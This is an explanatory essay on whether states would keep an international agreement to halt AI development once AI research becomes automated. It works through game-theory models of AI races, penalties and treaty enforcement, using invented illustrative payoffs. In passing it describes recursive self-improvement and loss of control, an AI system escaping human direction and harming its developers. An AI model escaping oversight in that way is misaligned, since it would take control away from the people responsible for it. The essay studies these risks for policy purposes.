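# How beliefs about the decisiveness of an AI lead affect the incentive to break international agreements

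## What is at stake when a state keeps or breaks an agreement on automated AI research?

An agreement on automated AI research would limit AI development once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research. Governments would sign it while that capability is still some way off. The obvious parties are the United States and China, which have the strongest developers. Whether either would keep the agreement depends heavily on what it expects to gain by automating AI research first. Some analysts think a lead of a few months could give one state lasting power over all other states. Others think rivals would catch up before the leader could do much with the lead.

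As of early December 2026, no binding agreement on automated AI research exists. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's word for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but it involves no commitment to slow development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Meanwhile, automation is well under way. In October, AI agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

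### What it means to automate AI research

*When AI builds itself*, an essay by Claude's developer, Anthropic, divides the work of building a leading AI model into two broad kinds, engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the machines and oversee training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

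AI systems now do some of both. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which is still the usual division of labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's agents as having reached the level of a "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

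Automating AI research matters strategically because it could lead to an AI system that designs and builds its own successor, which could then do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement. The supply of computing power, rather than the number of good human researchers, would then limit the pace of research. If each generation of AI also shortened the time to the next, progress might speed up sharply. This feedback is called an *intelligence explosion*, and it is expected to produce *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive work. Anthropic does not regard this outcome as inevitable. It reports that speeding up one step tends to expose another as the bottleneck. When its agents began to write more code, for example, human review of the code became the slow part.

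### The trigger, and why it comes at a bad moment

A *research-automation trigger* is an agreed level of AI's ability to do AI research at which treaty limits take effect. For example, two governments might agree to halt the training of more capable models once AI agents can complete on their own nine in ten of the tasks that researchers at a leading laboratory did the year before.

The closest published proposal to an agreement on automated AI research is *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. Its signatories, which would have to include at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI gets too close to *loss of control*, in which an AI system escapes human direction and harms its developer and rivals alike. The proposal builds on "if-then commitments", which Geoffrey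 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other scientists had recommended in *Science*. These are promises that take effect only if someone finds a dangerous capability in a leading model. An agreement triggered by research automation has the same structure but a different condition. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield 2025) describes the treaty in more detail and adds measures that governments could adopt immediately.

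There are decent reasons to wait for a milestone. States continue to benefit from AI in the meantime. Extra time to think is probably most valuable just before progress speeds up. By then, the signs of danger should be clear enough to persuade leaders who doubt them today, and AI systems will be better at helping people work out what to do.

Waiting for the trigger, however, makes compliance harder. When the agreement is signed, a state gains little by cheating, because nobody can yet automate research and a few extra months of work would not change that. When the trigger fires, every leading party is close to that capability, and a few extra months might be enough to reach it. The limits therefore take effect at about the time when a state may gain most by breaking them. In most agreements the parties get some practice at keeping their promises before compliance becomes this difficult, but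 here they get none.

*Reneging*, or defecting, means breaking an agreement one has accepted by continuing development past the agreed limit, whether openly or in secret. Anthropic expects secret defection to be the problem. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a developer that continues while the others pause could end up ahead. It adds that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Adjudication matters because a government that wants more time can deny that the triggering milestone has been reached and keep working during the dispute.

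Automation may also weaken one of the better ways of catching a state that cheats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would restrict research directly, relies on few people being able to do this work, likely only thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors can interview them, and some of them may report violations. A secret project needs fewer of these people once software does most of the research.

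### The prize

*The prize* is how much better off a state expects to be if it crosses first than if its rival does, so it includes the loss the state avoids as well as the gain it makes. Because the prize is an expectation, a government that is wrong about it will act on it just as readily as one that is right.

The top of the range is *decisive strategic advantage*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough to allow "complete world domination". A state that could disable every rival's nuclear weapons before anyone fired them, at little cost to itself, might have it. Being much stronger than everybody else is not enough. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but did not get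 the political outcome it fought for. He also separates two claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one: that some possible AI system would confer decisive advantage, and that a particular state could build it soon enough to justify the effort. A government has reason to break a treaty to gain or prevent world domination only if it believes the second claim about itself or its rival.

Most of the possible prizes are smaller than that. A state might expect its lead to bring better cyber weapons for a year, more leverage in trade talks, or a head start for its drug companies. Two further ideas largely determine how large a prize a given government expects.

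*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A *fast takeoff* lasts weeks or months, and a *slow takeoff* lasts years or decades. Suppose one state is six months ahead of its rival. If takeoff lasts three months, the leading state finishes before its rival begins, and for a while it has far superhuman AI while its rival has roughly human-level AI at best. If takeoff lasts ten years, the lead is a twentieth of that time, and the two states reach each new capability at nearly the same time.

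*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to rivals and through an economy by copying, trade, theft and adoption. A spy who steals the file that holds a finished model can erase a lead overnight. Adoption is slower, and it holds back the leader too. A state whose AI system designs excellent drugs may still have to wait years to learn what those drugs do to patients, and Anthropic notes that this is true even of a fully self-improving AI. The faster a capability leaks to rivals, and the longer the leader needs to turn it into money or weapons, the less the leader gains from being ahead.

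### Two motives for reneging

A government may break the agreement because it wants an AI lead, or because it fears that its rival is about to take one, even if it would happily have gone without a lead itself. In both cases, outsiders see the state continue training after it promised to stop. But the two motives call for different remedies, and a small example with invented numbers helps to distinguish them.

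Suppose two states have signed an agreement on automated AI research. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both renege, each has an even chance of winning or losing the race, so the average payoff is 0. If only one reneges, it wins and the other loses. Winning is worth 10 and losing −10 when the prize is large, or 2 and −2 when it is small. The table shows the payoffs for one state, which are the same for the other.

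| Size of the prize | This state's choice | Rival keeps | Rival reneges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Keeps | 3 | −10 |
| Large | Reneges | 10 | 0 |
| Small | Keeps | 3 | −2 |
| Small | Reneges | 2 | 0 |

The large prize produces a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither defected than if both did. The name comes from a story about two suspects held in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses, so both confess and serve longer than if both had stayed silent. In the table, if the rival keeps the agreement, a state gets 10 by reneging and 3 by keeping it. If the rival reneges, the state gets 0 by reneging too and −10 by keeping the agreement.

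With the small prize, the same two states are in a *coordination game*, or trust dilemma, in which each does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. The standard example is two hunters who can bring down a stag together. Each prefers to stay at his post if the other stays, but would rather chase a hare than wait for the stag alone. Here a state gets 3 by keeping the agreement with a rival that also keeps it, and 2 by cheating, so the wish to win gives it no reason to cheat. Fear that the rival will cheat still does, because a state that keeps the agreement then loses 2.

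How sure must a state be of its rival? Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the rival keeps the agreement, and let *w* be the value of winning, with losing worth −*w*. Keeping then yields 3*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average, and reneging yields *wp*. Keeping is at least as good when

*p* ≥ *w*/3.

When the prize for winning, *w*, is 2, the state will keep the agreement only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to comply. When *w* is 1, one-third is enough. When *w* is 3, the state must be certain that its rival will comply. Above 3, it will break the agreement even if it is certain, because it would rather win than have both sides comply.

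A larger prize thus strengthens both motives, because it raises what a state gains by cheating a faithful rival and what it loses if the rival cheats. The formula treats *p* as given, so it leaves out a further effect. Each government knows that the other sees the same prize. If the prize grows, the rival has more reason to cheat, so a sensible government lowers its estimate of *p* just when it needs *p* to be higher.

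Evidence that a rival is complying can reassure a frightened state. If inspectors could show that the rival's data centers had stopped, *p* would rise, and in the small-prize game that might be enough to sustain the treaty. Inspections do little to restrain a state that wants to win, unless the findings lead to punishment or let the rival catch up in time.

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, traces the fear of a rival's superintelligence to what James Fearon called a commitment problem, in which two sides can both prefer a bargain but fail to reach it because one of them cannot bind itself to honour it later. On Delaney's account, most governments would accept a rival's superintelligence over a war if its owner could guarantee to share the wealth and leave other countries alone. But no outside power could hold a state with decisive strategic advantage to that guarantee,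 or to any treaty it signed beforehand, and other governments can foresee this. Delaney's subject is pre-emptive war, but the reasoning applies equally to a government deciding whether to keep honouring a pause.

### Whether a penalty can be large enough

Treaties usually deter cheating by penalizing it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that much of the literature on AI agreements assumes violations would lead to sanctions or escalation to the United Nations Security Council. Such a penalty works if the violator expects to lose more from it than it would gain by cheating (the compliance condition, in its simplest form).

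If crossing the threshold first brings only a temporary edge, ordinary penalties may be enough to deter a violation. A state would gain perhaps a year of better cyber weapons, but could lose access to foreign markets and chips. If crossing first brings a decisive lead, there may be no penalty large enough, because the gain is close to the largest a state can imagine and the loss from letting a rival have it is about as large. Sanctions also come after the violation, when the violator may already be too powerful for anyone to sanction.

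People who have thought hard about whether an AI lead would be decisive give very different odds. Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. A commenter on the essay who had also spent some time on the problem put the chance below 10%, mainly because it would be so hard to destroy a nuclear power's ability to strike back. Two governments that differ this much could sign the same treaty, with the same inspectors and the same threat of sanctions, and have quite different reasons to keep it.

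## How large must a penalty be to outweigh the gain from breaking the agreement?

The penalty needed to deter a state from cheating depends on both what the state would gain and how likely it is to be punished, because a state that wins decisively may escape punishment.

### The compliance condition

A short formula shows how much difference this makes. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the literature. Take a government that trusts its rival to comply and is deciding whether to renege. Its decision depends on six quantities:

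- *w*, the chance that reneging wins a lead so large that nobody can punish the winner (in the earlier example *w* was the value of winning, but here it is a probability);
- *G*, the gain in that case;
- *π*, the chance that other states catch and punish the violator if it does not win such a lead;
- *P*, the penalty;
- *r*, the chance of catastrophe that reneging adds, for example through loss of control;
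- *C*, the cost of that catastrophe.

Reneging brings a gain of *G* with probability *w*, which is worth *wG* on average. With probability 1 − *w* the state fails to win such a lead, and it then pays *P* with probability *π*, so the expected penalty is (1 − *w*)*πP*. The added risk of catastrophe costs *rC*. Reneging therefore pays when

*wG* > (1 − *w*)*πP* + *rC*,

and the smallest penalty that deters it is

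(*wG* − *rC*) / ((1 − *w*)*π*).

The table shows this penalty for a gain of 100 and a *π* of 0.8.

| Chance of an unpunishable lead (*w*) | Expected cost of catastrophe (*rC*) | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | about 54 |
| 0.6 | 0 | about 188 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1,125 |
| 0.3 | 15 | about 27 |
| 0.3 | 30 | none needed |

Doubling *w* from 0.3 to 0.6 makes the necessary penalty three and a half times as large, because it doubles the expected gain from 30 to 60 and lowers the chance that the violator is still weak enough to punish from 0.7 to 0.4. The penalty needed at *w* = 0.6 is 188, nearly twice the value of the prize, and it is not clear that other states could impose one that large. If the largest penalty they can impose is 100, they can deter cheating only while *w* is below about 0.44.

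Better inspection lowers the necessary penalty only a little if it just makes punishment more certain. At a *w* of 0.6, raising *π* from 0.8 to 1 lowers the penalty from 188 to 150. Inspection helps far more if it catches the violator early enough to stop it from winning. If early detection cut *w* from 0.6 to 0.3, a penalty of 54 would be enough, even with *π* at 0.8.

Fear of catastrophe can deter a government from reneging even without a penalty. When *w* is 0.3 and *rC* is 30, the government's expected loss from catastrophe equals its expected gain from winning, so it has no reason to renege. But *r* includes only the risk that reneging adds, so a government that expects its rival to build the same dangerous system anyway may see little extra risk in building it first.

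### What the condition leaves out

The government in this example trusts its rival, and one that feared its rival would be harder to deter. Suppose it sees a one-in-ten chance that the rival will secretly cross first, values the resulting loss at 100, and thinks that breaking the agreement would avert it. This adds 10 to its expected loss from complying, and at a *w* of 0.3 the necessary penalty rises from 54 to about 71.

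A state might also win while complying, perhaps because the limits expire while it is ahead. The gain from cheating is then only the *increase* in its chance of winning. If the chance is 0.6 with cheating and 0.2 without, the necessary penalty falls from 188 to 125. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses this increase to compare treaties. In its simple model, the first side to defect becomes more likely to win the race, and both sides lose the safety that the agreement provided. The most stable agreement is then the one under which defecting first improves a side's chances least.

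Punishment can also come before the violator has won. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to convince its rival that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to override the rival's sovereignty. A rival that doubts this may start a preventive conflict. In the formula, an attack that stops the project lowers *w*. An attack that fails to stop it still does damage, which a government thinking of reneging should also count.

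*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) derives a compliance condition from the time that detection takes. A state that advances in secret has a limited window in which its rival may find out. If the rival finds out in time, the two sides end up in a contest. If it does not, the cheater breaks out. Compliance must be worth at least as much as this gamble, which means that the chance of detection must be at least

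(breakout − compliance) / (breakout − contest),

where each word stands for the cheater's payoff. In the paper's example a 32% chance is enough, even though inspectors take 31 months on average to find anything and a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time.

That 32% depends heavily on the payoffs. It implies a fairly modest prize, since the gain from moving from compliance to breakout is only about a third of the gain from moving from contest to breakout. If the breakout payoff grows while the other two stay the same, the required chance of detection rises towards 100%. A treaty can also include only so much inspection, because a country will not join if the burden of verification exceeds its gain from cooperating. Even when the condition holds, the two countries may still race, as in any coordination game.

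### How repeated dealings normally enforce treaties

No court can force the United States or China to keep a treaty, but states keep many of their treaties anyway. The usual explanation is that they expect to deal with each other again. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Each side can leave the other's satellites alone because it knows the other would retaliate in kind.

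A standard classroom example shows how patient the two sides must be. In the prisoner's dilemma that Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham use in *Discounted Repeated Games*, each player gets 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players follow a *grim trigger*, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting forever. Compared with continued cooperation, a player that defects gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round.

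Whether that is a good bargain depends on the *discount factor*, *δ*, which is the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), and defecting is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

In general, the threshold is the gain from defecting on a cooperative partner, divided by the difference between the payoff from that defection and the payoff when both defect. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* treats *δ* as the chance of another round, so players expect 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds in all. In the example, expecting two rounds is then just enough to sustain cooperation.

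The *folk theorem* generalizes this result. The simple version that Jackson and colleagues give starts from an equilibrium of the single round, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. If another outcome is better for every player than this equilibrium, sufficiently patient players can sustain it for ever, for example by using the grim trigger. This is fairly hopeful for treaties, since it means that two sufficiently patient states in a prisoner's dilemma can restrain themselves without an outside enforcer.

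### When one move can end the game

The grim trigger works only if the victim can hit back in the next round. Suppose that a surprise defection has a chance *w* of winning outright, after which the winner collects 11 a round for ever and the loser can do nothing about it. If the attempt fails, both players defect from then on, as before. Cooperation now requires

*δ* ≥ 2/(4 − 10*w*).

The threshold is 1/2 when *w* is 0, as in the original game. It rises to 2/3 when *w* is 0.1 and to 1 when *w* is 0.2, beyond which no amount of patience is enough. Patience ordinarily supports cooperation because a patient player cares more about future punishment, but here a patient player also cares more about a permanent victory.

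The problem posed by a decisive lead differs from a better-known one in repeated games, which arises when both players know which round is the last. Each will defect in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Fearon attaches little importance to this better-known problem, since cooperation can survive if the players are merely unsure when the last round will come. That uncertainty does not protect against a decisive lead, because the defector ends the game by winning it.

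Faster detection may give some protection. In Fearon's own model, a cheater collects extra until the other side notices and responds, and then both stop cooperating for good. The condition for each state to keep the agreement is

(discount rate) × (detection lag) ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)],

where *a* is what the state gets per year by cheating, *z* is what it gets by complying, and *c* is what it loses per year when nobody cooperates. Take a discount rate of 10% a year, a *z* of 0.5 and a *c* of 1. If cheating brings 2 a year, the agreement can survive a detection lag of nearly seven years. If it brings 100 a year, the lag must be under about eight weeks.

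If a lead can be decisive, the formula still overstates what inspections can achieve, because it assumes that the cheater's gains stop once the other side responds. Inspectors would have to find the violation, and their governments would have to act on it, before the violator won. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that if verification worked in near real time, a cheater would have to complete its decisive move very quickly, perhaps within hours. Few of the routes to dominance that people worry about seem that fast. Such monitoring would protect a treaty mainly by lowering *w*, and the size of the penalty would matter much less.

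### A long future makes bargaining harder

Fearon's main argument is that when states care a lot about later payoffs (a long "shadow of the future"), agreements are easier to enforce but harder to reach. Two states have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually prefer different versions. Fearon models this stage as a war of attrition in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will concede. The longer the agreement will last, the more each side gains from getting its preferred version, so the longer both hold out.

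In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they take a year on average to agree. If they discounted the future by only 2% a year, they would take five years on average, by the same formula. Fearon does not claim that every such negotiation stalls, and he expects shorter standoffs when going without an agreement is very damaging.

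An agreement that might fix the balance between the United States and China for decades would give both reason to hold out for better terms, for instance on how many AI chips each may keep. They could still be negotiating when AI reaches the milestone meant to trigger the limits. A quick settlement that favours one side could avoid this delay, but Fearon shows that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce because the state with the worse deal has more reason to renege.

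Quick agreement can also be a bad sign. If both governments expect the treaty to be unenforceable, neither has much reason to fight over its terms, and each may sign something vague that it doesn't intend to observe. Fearon concludes from this that scholars who study only serious negotiations will tend to underrate the problem of cheating, because those negotiations mostly take place where states already expect enforcement to be manageable.

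### Whether good compliance shows that penalties are unnecessary

Most treaties have weak penalties, and states seem to keep them fairly well. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, think it is a mistake to infer from this kind of record that strong penalties are unnecessary. Their argument would also apply to an AI agreement. They compare the mistake to a school board member who hears no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75%, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. States also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years on treaties that they expect somebody to break.

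On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its *depth*, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues give the example of two countries that would each set a 100% tariff without a treaty and have a discount factor of 0.95. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even endless retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%.

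They add that a punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it gained, whether or not the punishment is fair or resembles the offence. Retaliation in kind may fall well short of this in an AI race. If one state secretly trains for six months and its rival then resumes training too, this harms the violator somewhat, but the violator keeps the benefit of six months of extra training.

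Two historical cases offer suggestive but not conclusive evidence. SALT II, a US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty, allowed the total number of weapons to grow by 50–70%, which was close to what both sides had planned. Oil tankers are more instructive. Until 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil they could discharge at sea, and they exceeded the limit many times over. New rules then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, but the penalty was not the only reason, because the tanks were also much easier to inspect than discharges at sea.

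Some agreements fit the argument less well. START, a later US–Soviet treaty, cut warheads by 40% with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the treaty may be shallower than it looks, because the Soviet system that would have built those weapons collapsed. This is plausible, but it makes their claim harder to test. They do not deny that deep agreements sometimes survive without much enforcement.

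An agreement to halt leading AI research just as it becomes automated would require a very large change in behavior, since most developers would otherwise be speeding up. Good compliance with treaties that require little change is therefore weak evidence that states would keep this one.

### Violations that nobody calculated

Downs and colleagues were arguing against the "managerial school", which treats non-compliance mostly as a problem to solve and only rarely as an offence to punish. Its best-known advocates, Chayes and Chayes (1993), argue in *On Compliance* that few treaty violations happen because a state has calculated that it would gain. More often, the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to do what it promised, or the promised changes take time. They cite the political scientist Robert Keohane's survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations, which found only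 forty theoretically interesting cases in which the government faced a serious question about whether to keep an inconvenient commitment.

Chayes and Chayes also give three reasons why governments comply without constantly reassessing whether compliance serves them. Reassessing a policy takes scarce time and attention, so officials tend to follow the rule unless something important has changed. The treaty already reflects the interests of the states that negotiated it. Once a state has signed, a breach does it more harm than the same act would have done before. They suggest that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence without a treaty in place, the United States would have made a limited military or political response, but that building one in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have provoked hostility in all areas.

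This is a reasonable account of ordinary treaties, but several of its assumptions do not hold for AI. A government that reaches the trigger would have strong reason to reconsider whether to comply. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that states sometimes violate treaties deliberately, especially when the circumstances behind the original bargain have changed significantly, and they expect security treaties to demand strict compliance because the stakes are so high. They accept a level of compliance that is good enough overall, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. But if an AI lead can be decisive, even one deliberate violation may be unacceptable.

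The causes of innocent non-compliance that Chayes and Chayes describe would still be present. Two governments could honestly disagree about whether AI systems now do most of the work of AI research. A government might also try to stop its companies from breaking the agreement and fail. Chayes and Chayes recount that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme obtained supplies from firms in the United States and West Germany, although both countries were presumably trying hard to control such exports.

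A penalty severe enough to deter a deliberate attempt to gain a decisive lead could also be imposed on a government that misread the trigger or lost track of a private laboratory. The compliance condition leaves out such mistakes, but a government would have to consider them when deciding whether to sign.

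## What do game-theory models of AI races say about the size of the prize?

The compliance condition takes the gain from cheating as given. Game-theory models of AI races derive it from what a state gets by winning, what it gets by losing, and how much moving faster improves its chances. In most of them, a larger gap between winning and losing makes restraint harder. Their results differ on how far a shared danger can offset this, mainly because they use different assumptions about whether a state can reduce the danger by holding back alone.

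### Enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that many later ones build on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

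Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the size of the prize as a share of the value of success.

How much safety will a team give up? Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time when there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

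*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams and a *μ* of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 75% at an enmity of 1, 50% at 0.5, and zero at 0.25. With five teams it is 90%, 80% and 60%. Extra teams add to the danger because a team that will probably lose anyway has less reason to care how safe its own system is. This result is less robust than the one on enmity. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', extra teams can reduce the risk, since the winner is then more likely to be a very capable team that had no need to cut corners. (What teams know about each other also affects the risk.)

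*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a "rivalry coefficient", which is similar to enmity. A state's security is its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by this coefficient. In this model, every state cuts safety to the minimum, even if the coefficient is zero, because safety slows progress and isn't part of the payoff.

Armstrong and colleagues include the possibility of a disaster in their model, but they assume it is no worse than losing to a hated rival. A team with an enmity of 1 that expects to lose would therefore be no worse off if a disaster happened instead. Later models allow a disaster to be worse than that.

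### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organization RAND, reduces the race to four numbers. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one of them gets AGI first.

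- *A* is the payoff for being first.
- *B* is the payoff for being second, which comes from adopting the AGI that the other country developed.
- *x* is the chance that a country on the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than a half.
- *c* is the cost of haste, such as the risk of losing control. Both countries bear it if either one accelerates.

The prize is *A* − *B*. Anything that spreads the benefits of AGI to the loser raises *B* and makes the prize smaller.

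If both countries keep to the baseline, each has an even chance of being first and expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance to 1 − *x* and expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this inequality holds, and a coordination game when the cost of haste exceeds the left side.

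If *x* is 0.2, *A* is 100 and the runner-up gets 10, the left side is 0.3 × 90 = 27, so mutual restraint is stable only if the cost of haste exceeds 27. If the runner-up gets 80 instead, the cost of haste need only exceed 6. The table shows one country's expected payoffs in both cases when the cost of haste is 10.

| Payoff for second place (*B*) | This country's choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
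|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 55 | 18 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 72 | 45 |
| 80 | Baseline | 90 | 74 |
| 80 | Accelerate | 86 | 80 |

The danger is the same in both cases. Two governments could agree completely about the risks of haste and still be in different games because they disagree about what happens to the runner-up.

In the right-hand column, accelerating is better in both cases. One reckless country is enough to impose the whole cost on both, so *c* makes no difference to a country whose rival is already accelerating, however large it is. In the coordination game, a country should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is at least

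(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*.

With a *B* of 80 and a *c* of 10, that is 60%. If *B* rises to 95, it is 15%.

In this model, if haste had no downside, even a slight advantage to being first would make accelerating the better choice whatever the rival did. Mutual restraint would then be no better for either country than mutual acceleration, so neither would gain from an agreement. A small prize makes an agreement easier to protect, but the countries have a reason to want one only if haste has a downside.

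### When AGI could arrive in any round

Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The chance that it arrives in a given round is *h* (they work with the chance that it does not). In rounds without AGI, the countries still earn a return from ordinary progress, which is *k* if both keep to the baseline, *d* if both accelerate, and *f* for a country that accelerates alone.

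Suppose both enforce the baseline with a grim trigger. With the terms rearranged, their condition for cooperation is

*c* + [(1 − *h*)/*h*](*k* − *d*) > *h*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + (1 − *h*)(*f* − *d*).

The left side is what a country loses by cheating. Both countries will then accelerate until AGI arrives, so the cheater is certain to bear the cost of haste, and it also gives up the better returns of the cooperative rounds. The cheater's gain, on the right side, is a one-round head start in the race, which is worth something only if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI does not arrive, the cheater gets the extra return *f* − *d*.

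Here are the two sides for a *c* of 10, with invented returns of 5 for *k*, 3 for *d* and 7 for *f*.

| Chance that AGI arrives this round | Loss from cheating | Gain from cheating, *B* = 10 | Gain from cheating, *B* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.0 | 6.3 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 14.7 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 15.5 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 24.7 | 5.8 |

With the large prize, cooperation fails once the chance of AGI in the current round passes about 39%. While AGI is distant, one round of cheating seldom wins anything and the victim has plenty of time to respond, but when AGI is near, the race may end before the victim can respond. With the small prize, the agreement holds however near AGI is.

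If the prize is large, an agreement could therefore hold for years and then fail around the time the research-automation trigger fires, even if neither government has changed its mind about anything except the date. The model keeps *h* fixed, so it probably overestimates how stable the agreement would be in the early rounds. A government that knew *h* was about to rise could foresee the breakdown and start preparing for it.

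### Weighing the prize against a catastrophe

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a pause on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors were affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. They measure the prize and the catastrophe on the same scale, where winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). Losing control of the AI brings a loss of *C*, which can be greater than 1.

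Each state either pauses, which makes its system completely safe if it wins, or races, which gives its system a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Racing also makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on technological uncertainty (*σ*). When *σ* is low, speed largely decides the outcome.

Take two equally capable states and a *σ* of 0.1. If both pause or both race, each wins half the time. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time. From the formulas in the paper's appendix, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival when

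*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))/2 − 1,

and should pause even against a racing rival when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1)/2 − 1.

(The e here is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity.)

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pause if the rival pauses, once *C* exceeds | Pause even if the rival races, once *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
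| 0.3 | 0.1 | always | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In one game-theory model, when the winner takes all, a state will keep a mutual pause only if losing control of AI would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. When the winner's advantage is 0.3, the loser still gets most of the benefit, so the state will keep the pause even if a catastrophe does it no harm beyond the lost win.

The numbers in the last column are much higher because pausing alone does little to prevent a catastrophe. A state that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but the risk of catastrophe only falls from 15% to about 12%, because the racing rival will probably win.

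Roussel and colleagues name four outcomes. In *safe harmony*, *C* is high enough that both states pause whatever the other does. In *trust*, each will pause if the other does, as in RAND's coordination game. In *preemption*, both race. In *subversion*, the leading state pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. With equal states, a *W* of 1 and a *σ* of 0.1, the outcome changes from preemption to trust at a *C* of 1.6, and from trust to safe harmony at 8.9. So over most of the range where restraint is possible, it depends on what each state expects of the other.

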